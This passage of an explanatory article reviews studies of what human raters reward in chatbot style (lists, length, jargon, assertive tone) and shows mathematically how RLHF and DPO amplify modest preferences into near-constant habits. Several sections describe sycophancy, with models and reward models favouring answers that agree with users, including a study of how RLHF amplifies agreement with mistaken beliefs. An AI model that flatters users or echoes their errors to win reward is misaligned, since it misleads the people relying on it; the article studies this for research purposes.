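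The researchers then tested whether a model could use this variation. They fitted one set of weights to the half of the raters who had made the fewest choices. For each remaining rater, they adjusted only the weight for paragraphs versus lists, using between one and 16 of that person's conversations, and predicted the person's other choices. The predictions improved by up to 1.1% with 16 conversations. A large gain was hardly possible because only about one pair in six differs in its use of paragraphs versus lists. Choosing conversations in which the layouts differed strongly gave better results from fewer examples than choosing them at random.

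Adjusting only one feature has an advantage besides the gain in accuracy. A system that fits everything a person seems to like may also learn the person's political views and repeat them back. A developer who adjusts one feature can give users the paragraphs they prefer without changing the weights on political content.

### Which features raters actually respond to

All of these effects are correlations, as Movva and colleagues point out. Each regression controls for length but not for the other features. If answers with headings on LMArena also tend to be better organised or more complete, some of the 19 points are due to those qualities. For the same reason, the effects of different features can't be added together. The method also averages over prompts, so it could miss voters who like lists in a travel plan but dislike them in a condolence letter.

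In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability lose 34 points, probably because raters disliked being given advice they had not asked for. In the losing answers, a user who asks for stylish outfits for a formal event gets advice to rent or buy second-hand, and one who wants to build a first website gets advice about renewable-energy hosting. Hostility to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model may still learn to penalise sustainability wherever it comes up.

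There is some direct evidence that raters value the list format itself. Some Community Alignment raters wrote down why they chose an answer, and one explained that the list format made the route of a bike tour easier to read and understand. Movva and colleagues had a model compare 5,000 such explanations with the features active in each pair of answers. At least one active feature matched the explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. People don't always know why they prefer something, and a model judged the matches, but the result makes it less likely that the features are just by-products of whatever raters actually preferred.

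A correlation between a feature and raters' votes can shape a model even if the feature isn't the reason for those votes. LMArena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. In one experiment, researchers reversed the recorded choice in up to 1,000 of the pairs where this pattern was strongest and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 9% to 46%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other scores hardly changed. They did not try this with a feature of style, but a developer who wanted fewer headings could edit the data in the same way.

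### Can raters score style separately?

Asking raters to score each quality on its own scale seems a more direct way to find out what they value, but it works only if they can judge one quality without being swayed by another. A 2023 experiment gives reason to doubt that they can.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to check 900 answers for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and failure to follow formatting requests. Other crowdworkers gave the same answers an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by chat models of the time. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

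Hosking and colleagues also included some answers that belonged to a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no less true, and the researchers had told crowdworkers to judge truth regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression first and then let it influence each separate score.

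For their main experiment, the researchers varied the tone by adding instructions that made the models write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Two further versions used simple or complex language. Crowdworkers who couldn't see these instructions checked the answers for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group found a factual error.

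| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The crowdworkers missed errors in every version, but their count was much closer to the researchers' when the tone was cautious. The cautious answers had fewer real errors partly because they were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The crowdworkers' error rates were about the same for simple and complex versions, so complex language did not have the same effect as an authoritative tone.

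The researchers' count has weaknesses. They knew their hypothesis, and they checked about 300 answers across five versions, so each percentage is based on roughly 60 answers and at most about 15 errors. The crowdworker result is better supported, and it appeared again when the researchers grouped answers by how assertive other crowdworkers found them instead of by the hidden instruction.

Overall scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness (1 would be a perfect match) and 0.53 with complexity. Confident wording may raise the score, or good answers may sound more confident; the correlations don't show which. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar scores. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in many other ways.

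Crowdworkers who had just looked for errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than did the scores of people who had not. The questions that raters answer first can therefore change what they reward, which supports the idea behind Sparrow's preliminary questions about evidence. Developers could do the same for style, for example by asking raters about padding before asking them to choose between responses.

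### Verbosity and complexity in HelpSteer

In NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 trained raters gave some 37,000 answers separate scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Verbosity means the amount of detail. Complexity means intellectual depth, from what anyone could write to what requires an expert, so it is only partly a matter of style.

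Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence, but 0.26 with verbosity and 0.24 with complexity. Seven months later, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise with newer models, about 1,000 raters and at least three scores per answer. Verbosity's correlation with helpfulness fell to 0.06 and complexity's fell to 0.18, while correctness's rose to 0.94. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one score that the other accounts for, so verbosity's share of the variation in helpfulness fell from about 7% to under 0.5%.

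Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that verbosity and complexity influenced their raters less. That may be right, but the answers and prompts had also changed. The answers averaged about 1,500 characters instead of 500, and an extra sentence probably adds less to a long answer than to a short one. The prompts were requests that people had made to ChatGPT, rather than business tasks such as summarising documents.

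Raters could be rewarding detail even if the correlation were near zero, because the figures pool answers to thousands of different prompts. The most helpful reply may be one sentence for a simple question or a whole page for an essay request, and these cases cancel out in the pooled data. Preference training compares answers to the same prompt, where a longer answer might still have an advantage. Wang and colleagues also define correctness as including all the relevant facts without errors, so leaving out detail can lower an answer's correctness score and, through it, its helpfulness score.

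Raters agreed less about style than about helpfulness. In the final version of HelpSteer2, agreement was 0.79 for helpfulness, 0.55 for verbosity and 0.43 for complexity, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers widened this gap by removing answers whose helpfulness scores differed widely, but the order was the same before any cleaning, when the figures were 0.47, 0.34 and 0.29.

Separate scores are useful whatever the correlations mean. NVIDIA's reward model predicts all five, so it can learn to distinguish verbosity from quality. A model trained only on wins and losses has no separate verbosity scores to learn from.

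### The same answers, rated and compared

A style that does well in ratings may do less well in comparisons. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found that a person's ratings and choices often disagree. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) had found the same with answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. People rated answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose the better of two or called them equal. In 500 comparisons, the ratings implied the same result as the direct choice only 41% of the time. In another 45%, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 14% the two formats favoured opposite answers. Some of this disagreement is probably ordinary inconsistency, because it was concentrated in pairs of similar quality.

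Raters may treat dense writing differently when they compare answers than when they rate them. In one example, people who compared two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, while the ratings penalised the dense answer for its density. The paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with denser answers getting higher ratings and accuracy deciding the comparisons. The examples suggest that the format affects how raters judge density, but they don't establish which format favours it.

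Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between the answers people preferred and those they rejected. But they had limited every answer to 128 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, so they were unlikely to detect a preference for long answers.

The format also affected how much a model seemed to improve. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers by Alpaca. People judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When they compared answers directly, the reward model trained on comparisons raised Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 points and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When they rated answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points with the comparison-trained model and 5.0 with the ratings-trained one. Developers who both train and test with comparisons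 may therefore report a larger improvement than people would notice when reading one answer at a time, as most chatbot users do.

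## Who does the rating, and would other readers choose differently?

OpenAI sent InstructGPT's raters a voluntary survey, and 19 of them, roughly half, replied. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, though 22% is only about four people. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Only one respondent was African, a Zimbabwean, although a popular theory traces ChatGPT's use of "delve" to African English.

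OpenAI chose these contractors mainly for their handling of sensitive material. It checked how often candidates agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, and it scored the answers candidates wrote to a few sensitive prompts. It also asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge, and compared how they and the researchers ranked ordinary answers. OpenAI did not test their literary judgement, but the ranking test may have selected for taste indirectly, because candidates who liked different prose from the researchers would have agreed with them less often.

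Developers have published much less about later raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025), a position paper on disagreement among raters, cites an analysis which found that reports on major models almost stopped covering raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. The industry has reportedly moved from general crowdworkers towards specialists. Without those details, outsiders can't tell how far this shift has gone, or whether developers hire any of the specialists for their judgement of prose.

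### Judging answers to someone else's question

Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. The contractors who rated the answers had to guess what those customers wanted, and OpenAI acknowledged that these guesses could be wrong. The right length and tone depend on who is asking, so a rater who doesn't plan to cook a recipe may favor a thorough answer that would annoy someone who is cooking it.

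Raters also judge each answer without seeing the many others that a regular user gets. Someone who uses a chatbot every day will notice if it keeps opening with the same phrase. A rater who sees the phrase once may find it pleasant, and she cannot know from a single comparison that the chatbot overuses it.

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, studied how people read the answers they compare by blurring the text on the screen so that raters had to move the mouse over it to read it. The method is a cheap substitute for eye tracking, and earlier experiments found that the two give similar results. They recruited 300 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid each $3 to complete a tutorial and judge ten pairs. The 1,000 pairs came from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and three people judged each pair.

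Many people decided before they had read both answers to the end. They rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more as it went on, and they skipped about 40% more words in the answer they rejected than in the one they chose. In 54% of trials they went back to a section they had already read. They reread the answer they eventually chose 38% of the time and the rejected one 25% of the time. Among those who reread anything, 74% finished with the answer they chose, which suggests they were confirming a decision more than reconsidering it.

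If raters in real projects read this way, a weak opening probably hurts an answer's chances more than a padded ending does. Endings still have some influence. In the same Anthropic data, Movva and colleagues found that raters chose answers with a generic closing question slightly more often.

Raters who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as those who disagreed, so skipping text did not noticeably reduce agreement. Two raters chose the same answer 59% of the time, close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers. Raters who went back and forth between the two answers disagreed more often, probably because those pairs of answers were harder to judge. Uncovering text with a mouse is slower and less natural than ordinary reading. The answers also averaged under 150 words, so the experiment can't show how much raters skip in long ones.

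### Most disagreement is about taste or unclear requests

*Diverging Preferences* found that when raters choose different answers, it is usually not because one of them missed an error. Its researchers studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers: MultiPref, with four raters per pair, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. They counted a pair as divergent if raters disagreed about the winner and at least one had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

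The researchers then read samples of these pairs and recorded what seemed to have divided the raters. A disagreement could have several causes, so the percentages overlap. The table leaves out disagreements about refusals.

| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
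| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. The first answer went through a numbered list of factors in 356 words, and the second said in 53 words that it depends on the person. Neither answer is wrong, and a rater's choice depends on how much detail she wants. However, the causes of disagreement are the researchers' own interpretations, and when three of them labelled the same pairs independently, they agreed only moderately well.

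Reward models' scores largely fail to reflect these splits. The researchers trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores and measured the gap between the rewards it gave to the two answers in a pair. The average gap was 1.57 points when raters agreed on the winner and 1.34 when some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. A chat model trained with these rewards would be rewarded almost as much for a divisive choice of length or layout as for one that nearly everyone likes. The reward model was better at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones when the researchers had it predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number.

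### What writers change in AI prose

An edit carries more information than a vote because it shows which words a reader objected to and what she would have written instead. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) used edits to study and correct the habits of AI prose. They collected 1,282 paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction written by language models, each paired with a version edited by a trained writer. The writers made about eight edits per paragraph. The faults they addressed included clichés, ornate phrasing, poor sentence structure and unnecessary explanations. Models from different companies shared many of these faults.

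In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), the same researchers, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, then trained a reward model on the edits. They treated every edited paragraph as better than its original and also used quality scores from 1 to 10 for both versions. They tested the model on 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets. Experts made the judgements in four of the datasets, and LMArena voters made those in the fifth.

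| Test pairs | Who judged | Reward model trained on edits | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text against AI text | Experts | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| Long stories by people and models | Experts | 80.6% | 56.2% |
| AI drafts and edited versions | Experts | 72.6% | 37.8% |
| Two human texts | Experts | 67.3% | 47.7% |
| LMArena answers | Public voters | 51.0% | 55.4% |

The percentages show how often each model picked the same winner as the human judges, where guessing would give 50%. A model could earn the near-perfect score in the top row just by recognising machine prose, since a commercial program that only detects AI text scored 100% on those pairs. The 67.3% on pairs of human texts is better evidence that the reward model learned something about quality. GPT-4o nearly always preferred the AI text to the human one, which is a reason for caution when using a model judge to improve prose.

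The reward model did no better than guessing on LMArena's votes. Trained writers and the public may have different tastes, but if their tastes were opposed, the score should have been well below 50%. None of the models tested reached 60% on these votes. The researchers suggest that the public's judgements are broader and noisier. Voters may also have responded to things other than writing quality.

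Nine professional writers then checked whether the reward model could improve a text. For each of 100 AI drafts, a model trained on the edits produced 20 revisions, and the writers ranked the draft, a random revision and the revision with the highest reward. The highest-reward revision averaged a rank of 1.58, against 2.09 for the random one and 2.26 for the draft. The writers came from the same kind of creative-writing programme as the people who made the edits, so the result shows that a reward model can learn the taste of one fairly uniform group, but it is little evidence of how other readers would rank the same texts.

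### Trained readers and general readers

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared the preferences of trained writers and general readers. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. Three chat models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which, and no writer judged their own work.

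In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o model on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. The table gives the share of comparisons in which readers chose the AI passage. The study reports the shares for the fine-tuned models, and those for the prompted models are calculated from its odds ratios.

| AI passage | Question | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
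| Prompted model | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 51% |
| Prompted model | Which is better written? | 27% | 57% |
| Fine-tuned model | Which is closer to the author's style? | 74% | 80% |
| Fine-tuned model | Which is better written? | 58% | 70% |

When asked which passage was better written, the writers chose the prompted AI passage about a quarter of the time, while the general readers chose it more than half the time.

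The writers seem to have objected to recognisable habits of AI prose more than to machine writing as such. They were much less likely to choose a passage if a detection program scored it as AI text, while the score hardly affected the general readers' choices. Clichés accounted for about 16% of this effect among the writers. Fine-tuning on an author's books removed most of these habits. The program then flagged 3% of the passages instead of 97%, and the writers preferred the AI passages too.

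The experiment didn't test how the models acquired these habits. But if general readers like the habits or don't mind them, a reward model based on general raters' comparisons would do little to discourage them, whereas one based on trained writers' comparisons probably would discourage them.

The general readers' 57% is an average over very different choices. Their agreement about the quality of the prompted passages was 0.08, where 0 is chance, compared with 0.41 among the writers. Some general readers may have been careless, though the researchers had expected varied tastes. The writers were judging passages by their peers, and their higher agreement may reflect ideas about good prose that people trained in similar programmes share but other experienced readers would reject. The writers also had more reason to take their time, since they earned $75 for ten quality comparisons, while the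 general readers earned about $15 an hour.

A study of poetry found a similar result among general readers. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, collected 16,340 guesses from non-experts about whether a poem was by a well-known poet or by ChatGPT. The guesses were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, because people tended to take the AI poems for human ones. In a second experiment, other non-experts rated the AI poems higher than the human ones for qualities such as rhythm and beauty.

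Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and that non-experts mistook the complexity of the human poems for incoherence. A poetry professor quoted in the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* thought the preference might just be a matter of taste. The computer scientist Ernest Davis was harsher, titling his reply *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024). Since Porter and Machery tested only non-experts, their experiments can't show whether experienced poetry readers would have chosen differently.

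### Knowing that a machine wrote it

Readers who complain about AI prose usually know or suspect that AI wrote it, and that alone can lower their opinion of it. In their second experiment, Porter and Machery split 696 people into three groups to rate poems. They told one group that the poems were by people, told another that they were by AI, and told the third nothing about who wrote them. According to a Nature Asia press release, people who thought they were reading AI poems rated them lower on 13 of 14 qualities, whether or not AI had written them.

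In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) measured how labels affect judgements of style. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story, about an argument on a bus, in 99 ways. They took 30 of these versions in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own in the same styles. Then 556 people saw pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the intended style.

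Without author labels, people chose GPT-4's passage 55.3% of the time. That fell to 47.8% with correct labels and rose to 61.5% when the labels were swapped, so that GPT-4's passage appeared under Queneau's name. The passages were the same in all three conditions, so the labels alone changed the result by almost 14 percentage points.

Queneau's reputation may explain some of that shift, because the label for human writing included his name. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found the same bias, but only with language models as judges. Those models were also more sensitive than people to the original labels. Across 13 of them, GPT-4's passage was chosen 29.8% of the time with correct labels and 64.1% with swapped ones.

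In the exercise that bans the letter "e", GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. Model judges chose it in 11 of 38 trials when it was labelled correctly and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as Queneau's. People chose it less often under Queneau's name, in 6 of 33 trials compared with 12 of 31 under the correct label. These numbers are small, but they suggest that people rely less on the label when they have a rule they can check.

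AI labels probably explain little about raters' choices in preference training, because both answers normally come from models and a general dislike of AI text can't favour either one. Labels matter more when a developer compares raters' choices with complaints from the public, since a reader who dislikes a chatbot's style after seeing its name might have chosen the same text in a blind comparison.

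### Whose taste should count?

Chat models mostly serve people who aren't professional writers, so a developer could reasonably prefer general raters even if writers have better judgement. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that their general readers resemble the book-buying public more closely than the writers do. They also cite a blind quiz by *The New York Times* in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages and 54% preferred the AI text. A chatbot trained only on novelists' choices might write prose that its users find hard to read.

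The comparison with book buyers has limits. Writing tasks such as adverts, emails and short stories made up 46% of the customer prompts behind InstructGPT, but most people who ask for an email don't want literary prose. In an email, a writer's dislike of clichés may matter less than whether the recipient will understand the message. The experiments on trained readers mostly used fiction and non-fiction, with some marketing text, so it is unclear whether writers and other users would differ as much over an explanation of a tax form.

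General raters may not represent a model's users. The InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were younger and more educated than most populations, and Chakrabarty and colleagues limited their general readers to college graduates born in Britain or the United States. Xu and colleagues recommend choosing raters the way one would design an opinion survey. A developer would define whom the model is meant to serve, recruit set numbers of raters from different groups, and give more weight to groups that were still underrepresented. It would also publish each rater's choices separately so that other researchers could see which groups preferred which answers.

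## How does a slight preference become a strong habit?

Raters' preferences about style are often modest. In the LMArena votes that Movva and colleagues analysed, the answer with more headings, lists and bold type wins about 59.5% of the time. But a chat model trained on such votes can end up formatting nearly every answer. The preference can grow when the reward model learns from the votes, because the reward model may give a feature more weight than people do. It can grow again when the chat model is trained to earn high rewards, and this second step alone can turn a modest preference into a near-constant habit.

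### Reward models that overrate a feature

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether reward models react to style as people do. They chose five features common in model prose: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with users and validating their views) and vagueness (making many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

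These features are mixed together in ordinary preference data, so the researchers made pairs that differed mainly in one feature. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. In their jargon example, one version includes the term "hemodynamic homeostasis", and the other is a plain statement that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so any side effects of GPT-4o's rewriting were likely to appear in both.

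Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided the winner. Participants from Prolific judged four of the features. The vagueness questions required knowledge of language-processing research, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, knowing what the study was about. They then scored the pairs with four open reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. They also used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges.

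On average, the reward models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, but the rate varied widely by feature. The reward models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, people chose it about as often, and the two conflicted in only 12.6% of cases. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%.

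Reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The reward models showed almost no preference either way and had not learned how much people dislike jargon. On both jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority slightly more than half the time. On sycophancy, they chose the more agreeable version about as often as people did, but often in different pairs, and they disagreed with the majority in 40.6% of cases. The model judges chose the agreeable version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people.

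Averaged across all five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people. To find the source of this difference, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. The researchers suggest that reward models learn from such imbalances and exaggerate them.

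That explanation fits some features better than others. People also strongly preferred the structured rewrites, so the reward models did not exaggerate the appeal of structure in this test. The training data slightly favoured jargon, but people disliked it when the researchers isolated it. Technical terms may have appeared in answers that were better for other reasons. Length is a clearer case of a reward model adding its own bias, because people's preferences were about the same in the training data and the rewritten pairs.

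The 65.5% figure may not reflect a purely human preference either. In *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on why model answers are so alike, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) class Skywork's labels as "hybrid", unlike datasets that only people rated. Some of the preference for lists may therefore come from models.

The human majority is also a noisy standard. Based on Bharadwaj and colleagues' reported agreement rates, all three people agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs, excluding ties. Even a perfect model of public taste would sometimes disagree with a panel of three. But random disagreement among judges would not explain why the reward models leaned towards longer answers when people leaned towards shorter ones.

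### Adding counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models by adding examples in which the feature loses. They took training pairs where neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and kept the original winner. Training on these pairs is meant to keep the reward model from treating a feature such as jargon as a sign of quality. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, added some ordinary LMArena data for structure and jargon, and trained the reward models further on this data.

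The average rate of conflict with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Reward models and people also differed less in how often they chose the version with the feature. The average gap fell by about half, from 20.5 percentage points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. The table shows the change for each feature, with the range that the researchers' 95% confidence intervals allow.

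| Feature | Change in conflict with people (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. The reward models got slightly worse on sycophancy and structure, and the researchers attribute this to overcorrection. The original models had not chosen those features more often than people did, so counterexamples pushed them too far the other way. A developer who wants fewer lists can train against them, but the reward model would then match people's choices less well on these pairs.

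Bharadwaj and colleagues also combined the counterexamples for length, jargon and vagueness. The reward models then scored the longer version higher in 45.2% of pairs, which was closer to people's 33.7% but still well above it. The rate for jargon fell to about 23%, almost the same as people's. Their RewardBench score fell by about 0.9%. The researchers did not train a chat model with these reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how much the correction would change a chat model's prose.

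### From a reward gap to a habit

Even a reward model that matched people's choices exactly would not make a chat model use a feature as often as people choose it. RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started from:

$$\text{average of } r(y) \;-\; \beta \times \text{average of } \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here *y* is an answer to a given prompt and *r* is its reward. As in DPO, π and π_ref are the answer's probabilities under the model in training and the starting model. Both averages are over answers from the model in training. The second average, called the KL divergence, is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. β sets how strongly that difference is penalized, so a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point to increase reward.

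Rafailov and colleagues derive the best possible solution in a few lines. Putting both terms under one logarithm turns the objective into −β times the average of

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The bottom of this fraction is not yet a set of probabilities, because it doesn't add up to 1 across all answers. Dividing it by its total, *Z*, fixes that and changes the objective only by a constant. What remains is the KL divergence between π and the new set of probabilities, which is smallest when the two are equal. The best model is therefore

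$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

An answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times an exponential of its reward. DPO is meant to produce the same result, because Rafailov and colleagues derived its reward formula by solving this equation for the reward.

Suppose that raters prefer answers with a certain feature 52.4% of the time, a figure from research on chatbots' favourite words, such as "delve". Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that matches these votes gives the feature a bonus of ln(0.524/0.476), or 0.096. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the feature by exp(0.096/0.1), or about 2.6. If the starting model used the feature in 10% of answers, the odds were 1 to 9. They become 2.6 to 9, so the trained model uses it in a little over 22% of answers.

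Structured answers received 65.5% of the votes in the Skywork data. The reward gap is 0.64, less than seven times the previous one, but it multiplies the odds of a structured answer by about 600. A model that wrote structured answers 10% of the time before training would write them 98.5% of the time afterward, even though about a third of the votes went to unstructured answers.

The size of the effect depends heavily on β. The next table shows the same calculation for other values of β, always starting from a feature that appears in 10% of answers.

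| β | Share after training, 52.4% preference | Share after training, 65.5% preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 17.4% |
| 0.5 | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| 0.2 | 15.2% | 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 22.5% | 98.5% |
| 0.05 | 43.1% | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, training multiplies the model's odds of using a feature by the odds that raters chose it. A model that began by using lists half the time would then use them 65.5% of the time, as often as raters chose them. Any smaller β exaggerates the raters' preference, and the effect compounds if the reward model has already exaggerated it. Doubling the reward gap has the same effect as halving β, so at β = 0.1 it would turn a 52.4% preference into a 43.1% rate of use instead of 22.5%.

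Developers have a reason to choose a small β. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) tested two 7-billion-parameter models on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a model judge compares answers. Weakening the penalty by lowering β generally improved the scores until the penalty became too weak. Some of that improvement could be style, if the features favored in the preference data also raise the judge's scores.

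### Why real training falls short of the formula

The idealised worked example assumes that answers with and without the feature are otherwise equally good, that the bonus is the same for every prompt, and that training reaches the best possible solution. Real training stops earlier. PPO approaches the solution through many small updates, and *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that developers clip these updates and monitor the KL divergence to keep the model from changing too fast. The reward therefore pushes the model towards 98.5%, but a real model may get only part of the way there.

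Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the ideal solution makes a behaviour more common. Their main subject is agreement with users' mistaken beliefs, but this part of the theory applies to any feature of an answer. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the change in its frequency is

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where *p* is how often the starting model uses the feature, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the average values of e^(r/β) among answers with and without it. (Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the β used here, so their larger values mean stronger optimisation.) The feature becomes more common whenever *m*₁ is larger than *m*₀.

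Because of the factor *p*(1 − *p*), training barely changes how often a feature appears when the starting model almost never uses it. If a word appears in one answer in 10,000, a 2.6-fold increase in its odds takes it to fewer than three in 10,000, which no reader would notice. Reward can make a habit more common, but the starting model must already show it at least occasionally, whether from pretraining or from demonstrations.

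Lists can also become more common without earning a higher average reward. Suppose 95 in 100 answers with lists score 0.1 below plain prose, and the other five score 1 above it. On average, lists score slightly lower than prose. At β = 0.1, though, the exponential gives those five answers so much weight that the odds of a list rise about 1,100-fold. Shapira and colleagues show that a few very high-scoring answers can reverse the direction of change in this way when optimisation is strong. When optimisation is weak, the average reward determines the direction.

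Some developers skip reinforcement learning and use best-of-*N* selection, generating *N* answers and keeping the one the reward model scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters, so a tiny bonus for lists can have a large effect. If a model used lists in 10% of its answers, and the reward model scored every answer with a list even slightly above every answer without one, lists would appear in about 81% of the selected answers when *N* is 16 and 99.9% when *N* is 64. The increase would be much smaller if differences in quality usually outweighed the bonus.

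### Why answers become more alike

Amplification can also make answers to the same prompt more alike in ways no rater asked for, such as always telling the same joke.

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues found that models gave less diverse answers after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, according to *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The models they tested are now several generations old, but researchers still cite the result as evidence of mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few of the possible answers. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data, attributes mode collapse to objectives that overemphasise a narrow set of preferred answers.

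Later work points to the same stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. The study used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract common misconceptions. After preference training, for between 40% and 79% of the questions, repeated answers to the same question all meant essentially the same thing. Giving one answer consistently may be right for such questions. Uniformity is more clearly a fault in responses to a request for a story, where many different answers could be equally good.

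Preference data may favour uniformity even when raters don't want it. Zhang and colleagues argue that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, which they call typicality bias. They base this on older findings in psychology. For example, people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and they judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. A rater choosing between two equally good jokes may therefore lean towards the more conventional one.

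As a measure of how conventional an answer is, Zhang and colleagues use its probability under a base model. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, they write the reward as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

where *r*_true is how useful the answer really is and α is the strength of the typicality bias. Putting this reward into the exponential formula gives

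$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

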